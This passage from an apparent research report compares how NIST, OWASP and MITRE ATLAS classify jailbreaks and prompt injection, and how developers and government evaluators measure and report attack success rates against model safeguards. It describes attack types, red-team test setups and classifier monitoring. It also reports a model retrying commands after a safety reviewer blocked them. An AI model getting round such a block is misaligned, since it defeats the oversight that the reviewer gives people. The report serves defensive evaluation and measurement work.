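Of the other standards security teams consult, CWE comes closest to defining prompt injection. Its entry CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. This is close to Willison's idea of prompt injection, so it doesn't fit a user who persuades a model with no application around it to drop a refusal. A tester who files that jailbreak under CWE-1427 because both are linked to LLM01 reports a flaw in an application when there may not be one.

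ISO standards appear in these tables mostly as sources of requirements. pkgstats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes an open-source package, similar to OWASP's table, whose frameworks include ISO/IEC 27001:2022. That standard covers how organisations manage information security and doesn't classify attacks on language models. ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI systems. A tester can use requirements like these to judge a company's precautions, but not to classify an attack.

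*Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), offers business leaders a plan for securing the AI they adopt. It concludes that existing frameworks provide foundations but leave significant gaps. It recommends several independent barriers, so that security holds when one of them fails, and a company can follow this advice under any definition of a jailbreak.

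### From OWASP to ATLAS and back

Findings translate most easily between OWASP's list and ATLAS, since both describe attacks on AI systems, but the two divide those attacks differently. OWASP's LLM01 covers all three forms of ATLAS's LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) and the prompt-based part of its LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054). The other part of AML.T0054, changing a model's weights or safety mechanisms, seems to fall under OWASP's Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05).

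The next table matches five findings from ATLAS to OWASP's 2026 list. The matches are based on the definitions and the published accounts of the 2026 edition, not on OWASP's own mappings.

| Finding | ATLAS | OWASP 2026 | What the OWASP label alone tells a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets malware from a chatbot through role-play | AML.T0054 and AML.T0051.000 | LLM01 | Some input changed the model's behavior, but it could have come from a user, a web page or an image |
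| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak data | AML.T0051.001 | LLM01 and LLM02 | An input changed the model's behavior and information leaked |
| Someone retrains a downloaded model to stop refusing | AML.T0054 | LLM05 | Somebody tampered with data or a model, perhaps to plant a backdoor |
| An attacker refines a prompt before using it | AML.T0065 | No entry | Nothing |
| A job applicant triggers a hidden instruction by accident | No entry, because there is no attacker | LLM01 | An injection, with no sign that it was an accident |

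Totals reported under ATLAS can't be converted into OWASP totals, or the reverse. Suppose a tester has 50 findings. In 20 she talked a chatbot out of a refusal, in 20 she hid instructions on a web page, and in 10 she retrained a downloaded model. Leaving aside the overlapping label for direct injection, she would report 30 jailbreaks and 20 indirect prompt injections under ATLAS. Under OWASP's 2026 list she would report 40 findings for LLM01 and, if LLM05 covers private fine-tuning, 10 for LLM05. The totals differ because ATLAS groups the chatbot findings with the retraining findings, while OWASP groups them with the web page findings.

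In NIST's taxonomy, the chatbot findings would be NISTAML.018 and the web page findings NISTAML.015, and both would convert to LLM01 in OWASP's list. The findings on retrained models would have no number to convert. A table from NIST's taxonomy to OWASP's list, which Appendix A lacks, would therefore work for two of the three groups.

Volunteers have mapped LLM01 to ATLAS in different ways. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, which covers 30 OWASP entries, matches LLM01 with LLM Prompt Injection and with AML.T0043, Craft Adversarial Data. The second technique is much broader than attacks on language models, since it covers inputs altered to make a model err, including images doctored to fool image classifiers. The site explains that some entries match several techniques because attackers can carry out the same attack in different ways. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* groups LLM01 with System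 Prompt Leakage under Prompt and Input Manipulation, and matches the group with LLM Prompt Injection and LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068). It also links the group to the Map and Measure functions of NIST's risk framework, which are activities for the defender.

Each choice is defensible, because an attacker who encodes a malicious prompt has used obfuscation and has also, in a broad sense, crafted adversarial data. But if two teams converted the same finding, each using a different one of the two sites, they would send customers to different ATLAS pages. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* does attach a confidence note to its mappings, which is sensible because a match may be loose.

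### When the frameworks change

Translation can fail even between editions of one list. Respan's comparison shows that, of OWASP's 2023 entries, Insecure Plugin Design has since been split between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain, and Model Theft has been merged into Unbounded Consumption. An old finding about a plugin could therefore fall under Excessive Agency or Supply Chain, depending on whether the fault lay in what the plugin could do or where it came from. A finding about a stolen model now shares a label with attacks that run up computing costs.

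Category numbers are easier to get wrong than names because they can change between editions. In its article on the 2026 edition, Cyber Security News gives Unbounded Consumption the number LLM10, which it had in the 2025 list. Its 2026 number is LLM06, and LLM10 is now Improper Output Handling. The package that pkgstats describes also used the 2025 edition of the LLM list in April 2026. Anyone who applied the package's mappings to a 2026 finding labeled LLM06 would get advice about an assistant with too many permissions, when the finding was about runaway computing costs.

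OWASP prevents some of this confusion by fixing the framework versions in Appendix A, which, according to Invicti, cites them in a sources section. Readers can then check what an entry meant when OWASP linked to it. This matters for AML.T0054 because MITRE rewrote its definition in 2026. However, the mapping ages because MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so a tester using the newest release has to check whether an entry still means what it did in OWASP's version.

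### Sorting real cases by OWASP category

The tables above are based on definitions. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) instead uses actual cases, examining 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP Top 10. It uses directed content analysis, in which researchers start with categories from an existing theory or framework, read each text for material that fits them, and note what doesn't fit.

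Ogbanufe and Agrawal found "substantial but uneven alignment", with three kinds of gap. Some OWASP categories were underrepresented among the ATLAS cases, some vulnerabilities were specific to one type of data, such as text or images, and OWASP's categories did not cover what adversaries do to prepare.

Attack preparation is the easiest gap to predict from the two schemes. ATLAS has a tactic, AI Attack Staging, for steps such as training a substitute model to practise on, while OWASP lists weaknesses in an application. An attacker practising on a substitute model hasn't yet touched the application, so that step has no OWASP equivalent.

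The underrepresented categories probably have a similar explanation. ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do, and some of OWASP's risks need no adversary. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer is a case of Misinformation even if nobody involved meant any harm, so a shortage of such cases in ATLAS is weak evidence of how often they happen. One likely source of the gap over modality is that ATLAS covers many kinds of AI system, including malware detectors, while OWASP's list concerns applications built on language models.

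The result is useful evidence that the two schemes overlap on real attacks, but weak evidence that a finding keeps its meaning when translated. The work was presented as an early-stage paper at an information systems conference. It describes its result in words, as "substantial", whereas measuring how well findings translate would require a count for each category and a second person's labels for the same cases. MITRE's case studies also break each attack down into named ATLAS techniques, which gives a coder a strong hint. Someone working from a victim's raw account of an incident would have less help.

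The case of Storm-2139, the group that broke into Azure OpenAI accounts, shows how much classifying an incident depends on the coder's judgment. The group's bypass of Microsoft's safeguards fits OWASP's LLM01 category. Its use of stolen credentials could also suggest Unbounded Consumption, because OWASP's 2026 text, as Invicti quotes it, lists them among the ways to trigger expensive computation. Two careful coders could therefore disagree about whether to assign one label or two. Neither choice would tell a reader about the real harm, the sexual images of celebrities, because OWASP has no separate category for them.

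### OWASP's 7,714 incidents

OWASP faced the same sorting problem on a much larger scale when it built the incident record for its 2026 ranking. Steve Wilson described the process in an interview with the security firm ReversingLabs. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and built classifiers, programs that assigned each record to a category. The classifiers could sort 6,639 of the records, or 86%. The other 1,075 were left out of the totals, so if some kinds of attack tend to have vaguer records, the totals will understate them.

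Classifier programs apply the same rule to every record more reliably than a panel of people, but they can also repeat the same mistake. ReversingLabs gives no error rate for OWASP's classifiers, so readers can't tell how many of the 6,639 labels a human expert would have changed.

Ranking by incident count alone would have dropped prompt injection out of the top ten, so OWASP must have sorted the incidents into at least eleven categories. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders said they weighted the community vote three times as heavily as the incidents because the list is a consensus product and because a single noisy year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They said a quarter of the weight was enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incident data differed widely. Wilson added that this was the first time in three years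 that the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

The weighting alone doesn't quite explain why prompt injection stayed first. It came first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incident count, so if OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two rankings, prompt injection's average position would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure finished second overall, and Invicti reports that it ranked the same in the vote and the incident count. If both ranked it second, its average would be 2, ahead of prompt injection.

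OWASP must therefore have combined something other than positions. If it used the number or strength of votes, a wide lead in the vote could have kept prompt injection on top. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 balance determined every final ranking, which fits this explanation. Invicti instead gives the "defense effect" as the main reason that prompt injection stayed first, which suggests that the project's leaders also used their judgement. Which explanation is right affects whether the ranking can be read as a measurement.

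If strong defences keep prompt injection out of the databases, "the public count understates the risk", as Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP. This is plausible, but Wilson also told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers are improving faster than models learn to detect them. Both can be true if the effective defences are around the model, such as limits on what an assistant can access, so that injections succeed without causing anything reportable. In that case, the low count measures how often injections cause public damage and is weak evidence of how often they get past a model.

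The choice of databases offers another explanation. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in particular products, so they probably seldom record a user talking a hosted chatbot out of a refusal. OWASP counts that jailbreak as prompt injection (LLM01), so missing such cases makes prompt injection look rarer. If OWASP defined the two separately, the missing records would not have affected prompt injection's rank.

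Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data shows what has caused harm. Combining the two produces a reasonable list of priorities, but not an estimate of how often each problem occurs.

### Do different people choose the same label?

A shared scheme only helps if different people give the same attack the same label. Nobody appears to have published a study in which independent testers sorted the same attacks under NIST's, OWASP's and MITRE's schemes. The nearest figure is the agreement among the three people who sorted 400 prompts for Shen and colleagues, with a kappa of 0.925. But they only had to tell jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones, not decide whether a jailbreak was also a prompt injection or which ATLAS technique it used.

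Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance, which matters a great deal for a category as broad as LLM01. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two testers sort 100 findings into two categories and agree on 84. If each tester puts half of the findings in each category, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.68, which most researchers would call good. If each instead puts 90 findings in LLM01 and 10 in the other category, they would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The same 84 matches then give a kappa of only 0.11, because the testers agreed on just two more findings than expected by chance.

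A high percentage of matching OWASP labels could therefore reflect the breadth of LLM01 more than the testers' judgement. Claims that a scheme covers every case need the same caution. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) proposes nine domains of AI threat, divided into 53 narrower ones, and reports that this scheme could classify all 133 of the documented incidents from 2025 on which it was tested. That shows that every incident fitted some category, but a scheme with a single category called "AI incident" would also classify all 133.

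The nine domains include both Misuse and Adversarial, and a jailbreak could plausibly go in either, because the user is both misusing the system and attacking it. The taxonomy's 53 definitions may settle where it belongs, but only a test with more than one coder could show whether people apply them in the same way. The taxonomy is meant to connect technical threats to kinds of business loss so that companies can estimate risk in money, and for that it may be enough that each incident ends up in some category with a cost attached.

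Automated testing tools could make labels more consistent, but only within one tool. Respan says that its red-teaming product attaches OWASP and ATLAS identifiers to every confirmed finding, along with the decisive prompt and either the model's response or the action it took. Two Respan customers would probably get the same label for the same attack, but a rival's product might use a different mapping. The prompt and response are more useful to outside readers than the identifiers, because anyone who disputes the label can use them to reclassify the attack.

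## Which terms do developers and government evaluators use in safeguard reports?

Developers mostly write safeguard reports in terms from their own safety policies, and the government bodies that test their models have added a few terms of their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the most capable model the company had widely released by September 2026, defines "jailbreak" and, like NIST, treats prompt injection as a different kind of attack. But its reference list includes nothing from NIST, OWASP or MITRE, and its sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and safeguards use none of their identifiers.

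OpenAI does use shared identifiers for ordinary software flaws. Elsewhere in the card, it cites two by their CVE numbers, which come from a public catalogue that MITRE runs. Each CVE number identifies one flaw, so anyone can look it up and see whether a fix exists. But AML.T0054 covers every way of jailbreaking a model, so readers could not have learned from it which attacks OpenAI had tried.

Much of the developers' vocabulary comes from their frameworks, policies that set out which AI capabilities they consider dangerous and what precautions those capabilities require. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member company has published one. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which compares reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, refers to these frameworks where they supply the vocabulary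 for a company's claims.

Developers' frameworks group risks by kind of harm, while NIST and MITRE classify kinds of attack. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI likewise reports separate results for jailbreaks that seek biological, violent and cyber content, though the attack method may be the same in each.

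### OpenAI's definitions

The table gives OpenAI's four main terms for attacks, with the closest matches in the schemes of NIST, OWASP and MITRE.

| Term | OpenAI's definition | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | "adversarial prompts designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance" | Depends on the attacker's purpose, as in NIST's glossary, but doesn't require the attacker to be the user. Leaves out changes to the weights, which MITRE includes |
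| Direct prompt injection | An attack in which "a user attempts to override higher-priority system or developer instructions" | Close to NIST's term and much narrower than OWASP's |
| Indirect prompt injection | Malicious instructions in third-party content that try to "redirect an agent beyond the user's request" | All three schemes have this category, but OpenAI's wording covers only agents |
| Universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that can "succeed across many different prohibited requests" without a redesign for each | Close to what NIST calls "universal" |

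OpenAI also calls direct prompt injections "instruction hierarchy" violations, after the ranking that puts system and developer instructions above the user's. Like the Astra card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, have separate sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI groups the two under robustness. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 puts prompt injection under agentic safety, along with malicious use of coding agents and automated influence operations. A reader looking for all the attacks on a model's safeguards would have to check different sections of the two companies' reports.

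OpenAI's definition of a jailbreak mentions only refusal training, but later in the Astra card OpenAI describes a search for jailbreaks against the model and its other safeguards together. If a prompt gets past the model's refusals but a separate filter blocks the answer, it counts as a jailbreak under the definition but not in the search. NIST's 2025 edition leaves the same uncertainty about filters.

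### What "without safeguards" leaves in place

Astra has several layers of safeguards. After refusal training, the next layer uses classifiers to monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI applies this layer only to higher-risk uses. In every conversation, a fast classifier also looks for biological or cyber topics and passes what it finds to a second model, which can block the response. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that cross its risk thresholds.

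OpenAI counts refusal training as one of these layers. It describes its main jailbreak tests as run "without the safeguards we use in production", but the tests leave refusal training in place and measure how well the model itself refuses. OpenAI explains this clearly in the card, though a reader who saw only the quoted phrase might assume the model had no protection at all.

OpenAI uses a different term, "helpful-only", for a model whose refusals have actually been removed. It uses these versions to find out how much a model could help with dangerous biology if it never refused. A helpful-only model isn't jailbroken even under MITRE's definition, because its owner, not an attacker, removed the refusals.

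Test configurations can also differ in their system prompts. Anthropic reported that safety instructions in the system prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat service, than through the API with no system prompt, although the model weights were the same. A test result for "Opus 5" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which product the testers used.

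Such differences can be large. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt injection success rates by product setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

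### What counts as a successful attack

OpenAI's definition of a jailbreak covers any prompt designed to get past refusal training, but the company's results depend on narrower tests of success. Seven sets of tests in the Astra card used different standards.

| Test of Astra | Safeguards in use | What counted as a failure of the safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Refusal training only | The model doesn't refuse to give unsafe help | Refused 91.5% to 98.3%, depending on the subject |
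| Jailbreaks over several turns | Refusal training only | At least one attempt within a set budget obtains unsafe help | Better than earlier models |
| OpenAI's indirect prompt injections | Not stated in the section | The attack defeats the model's resistance to planted instructions | Resisted 99.79% |
| Gray Swan's indirect prompt injections | A version with safeguards enabled | At least one of 15 attempts succeeds | 8.5% |
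| OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks | The model with its safeguards | A working exploit or, in the search for new attacks, help in developing one | No exploits from known jailbreaks, but the search found new ones |
| Red-teaming by four private organisations | The model with its safeguards | A jailbreak that meets OpenAI's severity criteria | None found |
| SecureBio's biology requests | A version with safeguards enabled | A substantive answer to a request the model should refuse | Refused 82.9% |

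OpenAI used other models to write the fixed prompts as attacks that would defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks that sought high-risk biological help, and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI warns that the older models' rates don't represent ordinary use. In a separate post about Astra, OpenAI wrote that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber "requests", against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those requests were also attacks written to beat earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks.

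The multi-turn tests use what OpenAI calls an attacker budget, the number of attempts an attacker may make. For a budget of *n*, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attempts. This is a much harder standard than an average. A model that resists 99% of attempts would resist all of 100 attempts only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), if each attempt had the same independent chance of success.

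The Opus 4.6 figures show that real attempts are not independent. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would get through within ten attempts 86% of the time (1 − 0.822¹⁰). The measured rate was still below 79% after 200. Probably some test scenarios were easy to attack and others could not be broken however often the attacker tried. Readers can't calculate the rate for 200 attempts from the rate for one, so a report has to give both.

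Gray Swan, which develops tests of AI systems' resistance to attack, measures whether planted text leads an agent to take harmful actions such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. Anthropic has also used one of its tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Two developers use the same outside tester and the same number of attempts, which is closer to a common unit of measurement than any term they share.

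The private red-teamers worked to the strictest standard. OpenAI rates a jailbreak by its "coverage gain" and then by "capability degradation". The card doesn't define these terms, but coverage gain appears to mean how much prohibited behavior the jailbreak unlocks, and capability degradation how much worse it makes the model at the task. For cyberattacks, OpenAI measures capability degradation with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component for a model to turn into working attacks. A jailbreak would score badly if it got the model to talk about hacking but made it much worse at hacking.

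This is a sensible way to identify the jailbreaks that matter most. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in capability tests, so it has the skill that a serious jailbreak would unlock, though OpenAI suspects that Astra's familiarity with old flaws inflated the score. OpenAI reports that the four organisations found no jailbreaks that met its criteria, but they may have found lesser ones. Under NIST's definition, each of their attempts was a jailbreak, whether or not it worked.

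SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and allows harmless ones. The results don't depend on anyone finding a jailbreak. SecureBio counts a reply as a refusal if the system blocks it, or if a jury of models judges that it doesn't really answer the question. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and answered the other 17.1%. None of the three schemes clearly covers these safeguard failures, which occur in reply to plain questions. In an earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that answers that weren't refusals varied in how dangerous they were.

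Even a result of zero successful attacks depends on the test. OpenAI tested dots, its always-on agents built on Astra, with 16,600 malicious emails mixed among harmless ones and recorded no successful attacks. But human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information. OpenAI changed its policies on when an agent must ask for confirmation, and wrote that the remaining known vulnerabilities typically required a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

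### "Universal jailbreak"

OpenAI uses "universal jailbreak" to mean one that works for many different prohibited requests, so an attacker doesn't have to find a new one for each question. OpenAI assumes that somebody trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with many steps, which a universal jailbreak could let them get. It is therefore less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards.

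"Universal" describes the range of requests a jailbreak works on, not the number of models, which NIST covers with "transferable". A universal jailbreak for Astra might fail completely against Claude.

OpenAI gives no number for "many". Anthropic used a stricter rule in a public test of its filters, reported in early 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if a single approach got answers to all ten. An approach that worked on nine would not have counted, but it could easily meet OpenAI's definition or NIST's, which only requires a range of queries. The paper also describes universal jailbreaks as ways of prompting that let users carry out harmful processes over many exchanges, a practical purpose that NIST's definition lacks.

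The difference matters in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic called the reported jailbreak "non-universal". If the method of getting code repaired worked on any code, an attacker could have reused it for hundreds of requests, all of the same kind. It is unclear whether those would be "many different" requests under OpenAI's wording. Anthropic's claim would have been better supported if it had said how many kinds of request it had tried.

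OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of Astra's kind, and that it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured safeguards in a similar way. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse had risen from about ten minutes on one model to more than seven hours on a later one.

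OpenAI reports its own effort in computing time. One part of its automated search used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, not counting the models that carried out the attacks. The testers could also read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. The search found new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits. OpenAI says it has taken measures against them but doesn't say whether any were universal.

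### Failures that are not jailbreaks

OpenAI's account of the cyber threat lists reusable jailbreaks next to "fragmented workflows" and "compromised trusted identities". In a fragmented workflow, a user assembles a harmful project from steps that OpenAI would allow individually, spread over different conversations, accounts or products. Split tasks like this fit badly into all three schemes. OpenAI says it assesses cyber risk across whole operations and campaigns, which makes it possible to notice the pattern within its own products.

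Compromised identities matter because OpenAI doesn't give every user the same limits. Its Daybreak Blue programme gives vetted security professionals a more permissive version of the service. Astra completed 2.4% of test requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a flaw is real) with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI can also make the model refuse more often for accounts it considers high-risk. The same attack code could be an ordinary answer for one customer and evidence of a bypass for another, so testers need to record what kind of account they used.

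OpenAI also reports cases in which a model tries to get round a restriction. Its coding tool, Codex, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model blocks commands that it judges unsafe. In a test of what happens after a command is blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs, usually by trying something similar again, while Astra never did. No outsider tried to manipulate the model, so these attempts are neither jailbreaks nor prompt injections under NIST's or MITRE's definitions. OWASP's closest term is Excessive Agency, but that describes an application that gives a model too much freedom, whereas Sol tried to exceed the freedom it had.

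Readers should also note the date of a system card, because figures like that 5% can change. In an appendix that OpenAI added on 22 September 2026, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 7.3% because the company had slightly changed the test. Google's cards can change too, according to the introduction to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

### "Mitigations" at Google

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "mitigation" where this report uses "safeguard", and the term covers a wider range of measures. The framework aims to identify levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risk if the company took no extra measures. It separates security mitigations from deployment mitigations. Security mitigations help stop unauthorised people from copying a model's weights, which matters because anyone who has the weights can remove most of the safeguards (Google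 DeepMind, 2025). Deployment mitigations deal with misuse of a model that Google has made available.

If someone steals a model and trains away its refusals, MITRE and NIST both have a term for the retraining, but in Google's vocabulary the main failure is the theft, which the company would rely on its security mitigations to prevent. This approach makes sense for a company that keeps its weights secret, but it would be of little use to one that publishes them.

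### Government evaluators and guidance

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, but it also uses terms that aren't in NIST's taxonomy. In January 2025, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it published a technical post on "agent hijacking". It described this as a type of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent reads, so that the agent does something harmful. The term is narrower than indirect prompt injection because it requires an agent, so planted text that only makes a chatbot give a false summary would not count.

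CAISI tested hijacking and jailbreaking separately in its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the hijacking test, it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading US models. In the jailbreaking test, which used a common technique, the DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. A response was enough to count against a model in the jailbreaking test, a much lower bar than the working exploit OpenAI looks for on ExploitBench.

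The UK institute has published the most systematic vocabulary for evaluating safeguards, in its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). It asks developers to begin with "safeguard requirements", a statement of the outcomes they want to prevent, the people they expect to attempt them, and their assumptions. Developers then describe their safeguards, collect evidence that these are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify their conclusion. A developer that followed these steps would have to define a successful bypass before counting any.

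The institute also divides safeguards by what they do. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, stop users from getting dangerous help from the model. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, control who can use the model. Maintenance safeguards, such as schemes that reward people for reporting new jailbreaks, keep the others working. With these terms, a tester could record a forged credential as the failure of an access safeguard, although it doesn't fit NIST's, OWASP's or MITRE's definition of a jailbreak. The terms don't describe how an attack works, so the tester could use them together with an ATLAS identifier.

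The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on cyber risk describes how firms specify the point at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards, and then have to decide which safeguards are sufficient. That decision depends on a judgement about acceptable risk, so no definition of a jailbreak can settle it. OpenAI's leadership made that judgement for Astra using an internal safeguards report. The system card contains only a public summary, and OpenAI withheld some details because they could help attackers. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that an outside reader should be able to follow the steps from a measured behavior to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. For Astra, readers can follow many of the measurements, but not everything that persuaded OpenAI that the safeguards were sufficient.

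## Has a shared vocabulary made safeguard reports more comparable?

Shared terms alone cannot make safeguard reports comparable, and there is little sign so far that the terms from NIST, OWASP or MITRE have made them so. Two developers' published jailbreak success rates may differ in which events they count, what qualifies as success, how many tries attackers get and which kinds of harm are tested. A common definition of "jailbreak" removes only the first of these differences.

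A direct test would compare safeguard reports from before and after their writers adopted one of the schemes. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra uses none of them, so this comparison isn't yet possible for one of the largest developers. Research on attack success rates and benchmark builders' experience provide less direct evidence, most of which suggests that differences in testing matter at least as much as differences in wording.

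### What two reports need to have in common

Readers can compare two attack success rates if the reports match in four respects:

- They count the same kind of event. One report may count only prompts that users type, while another also counts text hidden in documents or models that somebody has retrained.
- They use the same rule for success. A tester might count any reply that isn't a refusal, or only a reply that would really help someone cause harm.
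- The attempts are similar. It matters which attacks the testers used, how many tries they allowed and what the attacker could see and change.
- The tests cover similar harms. A model may refuse nearly every request about weapons and still copy out a protected book.

NIST, OWASP and MITRE mainly define events. MITRE's definition also bears on what counts as success, since it requires outputs that the model should withhold, and NIST's terms for an attacker's access help testers describe their attempts. But none of the three definitions specifies how many attempts to allow or how to judge an ambiguous reply.

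### One test record, three success rates

The same test can give very different results depending on which event is counted. The table shows an invented record of 1,000 attacks on one model and which attempts count under NIST's 2025 definition of a jailbreak, OWASP's prompt injection entry (LLM01) and MITRE's July 2026 definition of a jailbreak (AML.T0054).

| Type of attempt (invented data) | Attempts | Successes | NIST jailbreak | OWASP LLM01 | ATLAS jailbreak |
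|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's prompt seeks output the model should withhold | 600 | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden text tries to hijack an agent's task | 300 | 60 | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning aims to remove the model's refusals | 100 | 90 | No | No | Yes |
| Success rate | | | 30/600 = 5% | 90/900 = 10% | 120/700 = 17.1% |

The ATLAS column assumes that the hijacked agent did only what it was normally allowed to do, such as forwarding an email. If the hidden text had made the agent override its safety behavior, MITRE's definition would cover those attempts too.

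All three rates are correct, but the choice of rate can change which model looks safer. Suppose a second developer runs the same 600 prompts and 300 hidden-text attacks on its own model. If 48 of the prompts and 15 of the hidden-text attacks succeed, its NIST jailbreak rate is 8%, worse than the first developer's 5%, but its OWASP prompt injection rate is 7% (63 of 900), better than the first developer's 10%. A single rate for each model wouldn't show that a customer worried about misuse by users would prefer the first model, while one who wanted an agent to read incoming email would prefer the second.

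Agreeing on a definition doesn't remove the problem, because the rate also depends on the mix of attacks. If the first developer had run 300 user prompts and 600 hidden-text attacks, with each type succeeding as often as before, the rate under OWASP's definition would be 135 out of 900, or 15%, instead of 10%, even though the model would be no weaker.

Publishing the separate rows solves both problems, because readers can calculate all three rates from the table, which they could not reconstruct from "10%" alone.

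The number of attempts also affects how well reports can be compared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier statistical work that found small evaluations give wide confidence intervals and unreliable comparisons. For a 5% success rate, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 7% with 30 successes in 600 attempts, but from about 2% to 14% with 3 successes in 60. These intervals assume that the attempts are independent, which repeated attacks on the same model often aren't, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

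### NIST on incomparable results

In the 2025 edition's section on evaluation (4.1.3), Vassilev and colleagues write that a lack of reliable benchmarks makes results from papers in their field "routinely incomparable", because the papers use different assumptions and methods. They call for more work on standardised benchmarks.

The passage is about research papers on defences against evasion and poisoning, not developers' safeguard reports. In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it, for example by making a car's software classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Quoting the passage as NIST's verdict on system cards would go beyond what it covers.

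Researchers on evasion and poisoning already had names for the attacks they studied, and NIST's taxonomy gives several kinds of each their own numbers. Vassilev and colleagues blame the incomparable results in this research on benchmarks, assumptions and methods, and don't mention terminology. They describe their own definitions as a starting point for agreeing on key concepts.

Vassilev and colleagues also point out that new defences often look very strong against known attacks and then fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen. They therefore want researchers to try to break their own defences, which is slow and difficult work. If one developer attacks its safeguards for months and another tests its safeguards against a public list of old prompts, the second will probably report the lower attack success rate, even if both use NIST's terms correctly.

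Safeguards also have drawbacks. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring a defence's effect on several qualities together, such as accuracy and resistance to attack, because a defence that improves one and harms the other is not clearly better. A chatbot's safeguards can similarly make it refuse harmless requests. Attacks on a model that refuses everything would have a 0% success rate under any definition of a jailbreak.

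### When can attack success rates be compared?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft give the most detailed answer in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). They argue that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack works better. They compare such conclusions to judging a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

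In their account, a comparison is sound if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the quantities the two rates estimate. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each test measures the quantity it is supposed to. To meet the first condition, testers need to state what counts as success, which harmful goals they have in mind and what the attacker can do.

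#### Different numbers of tries

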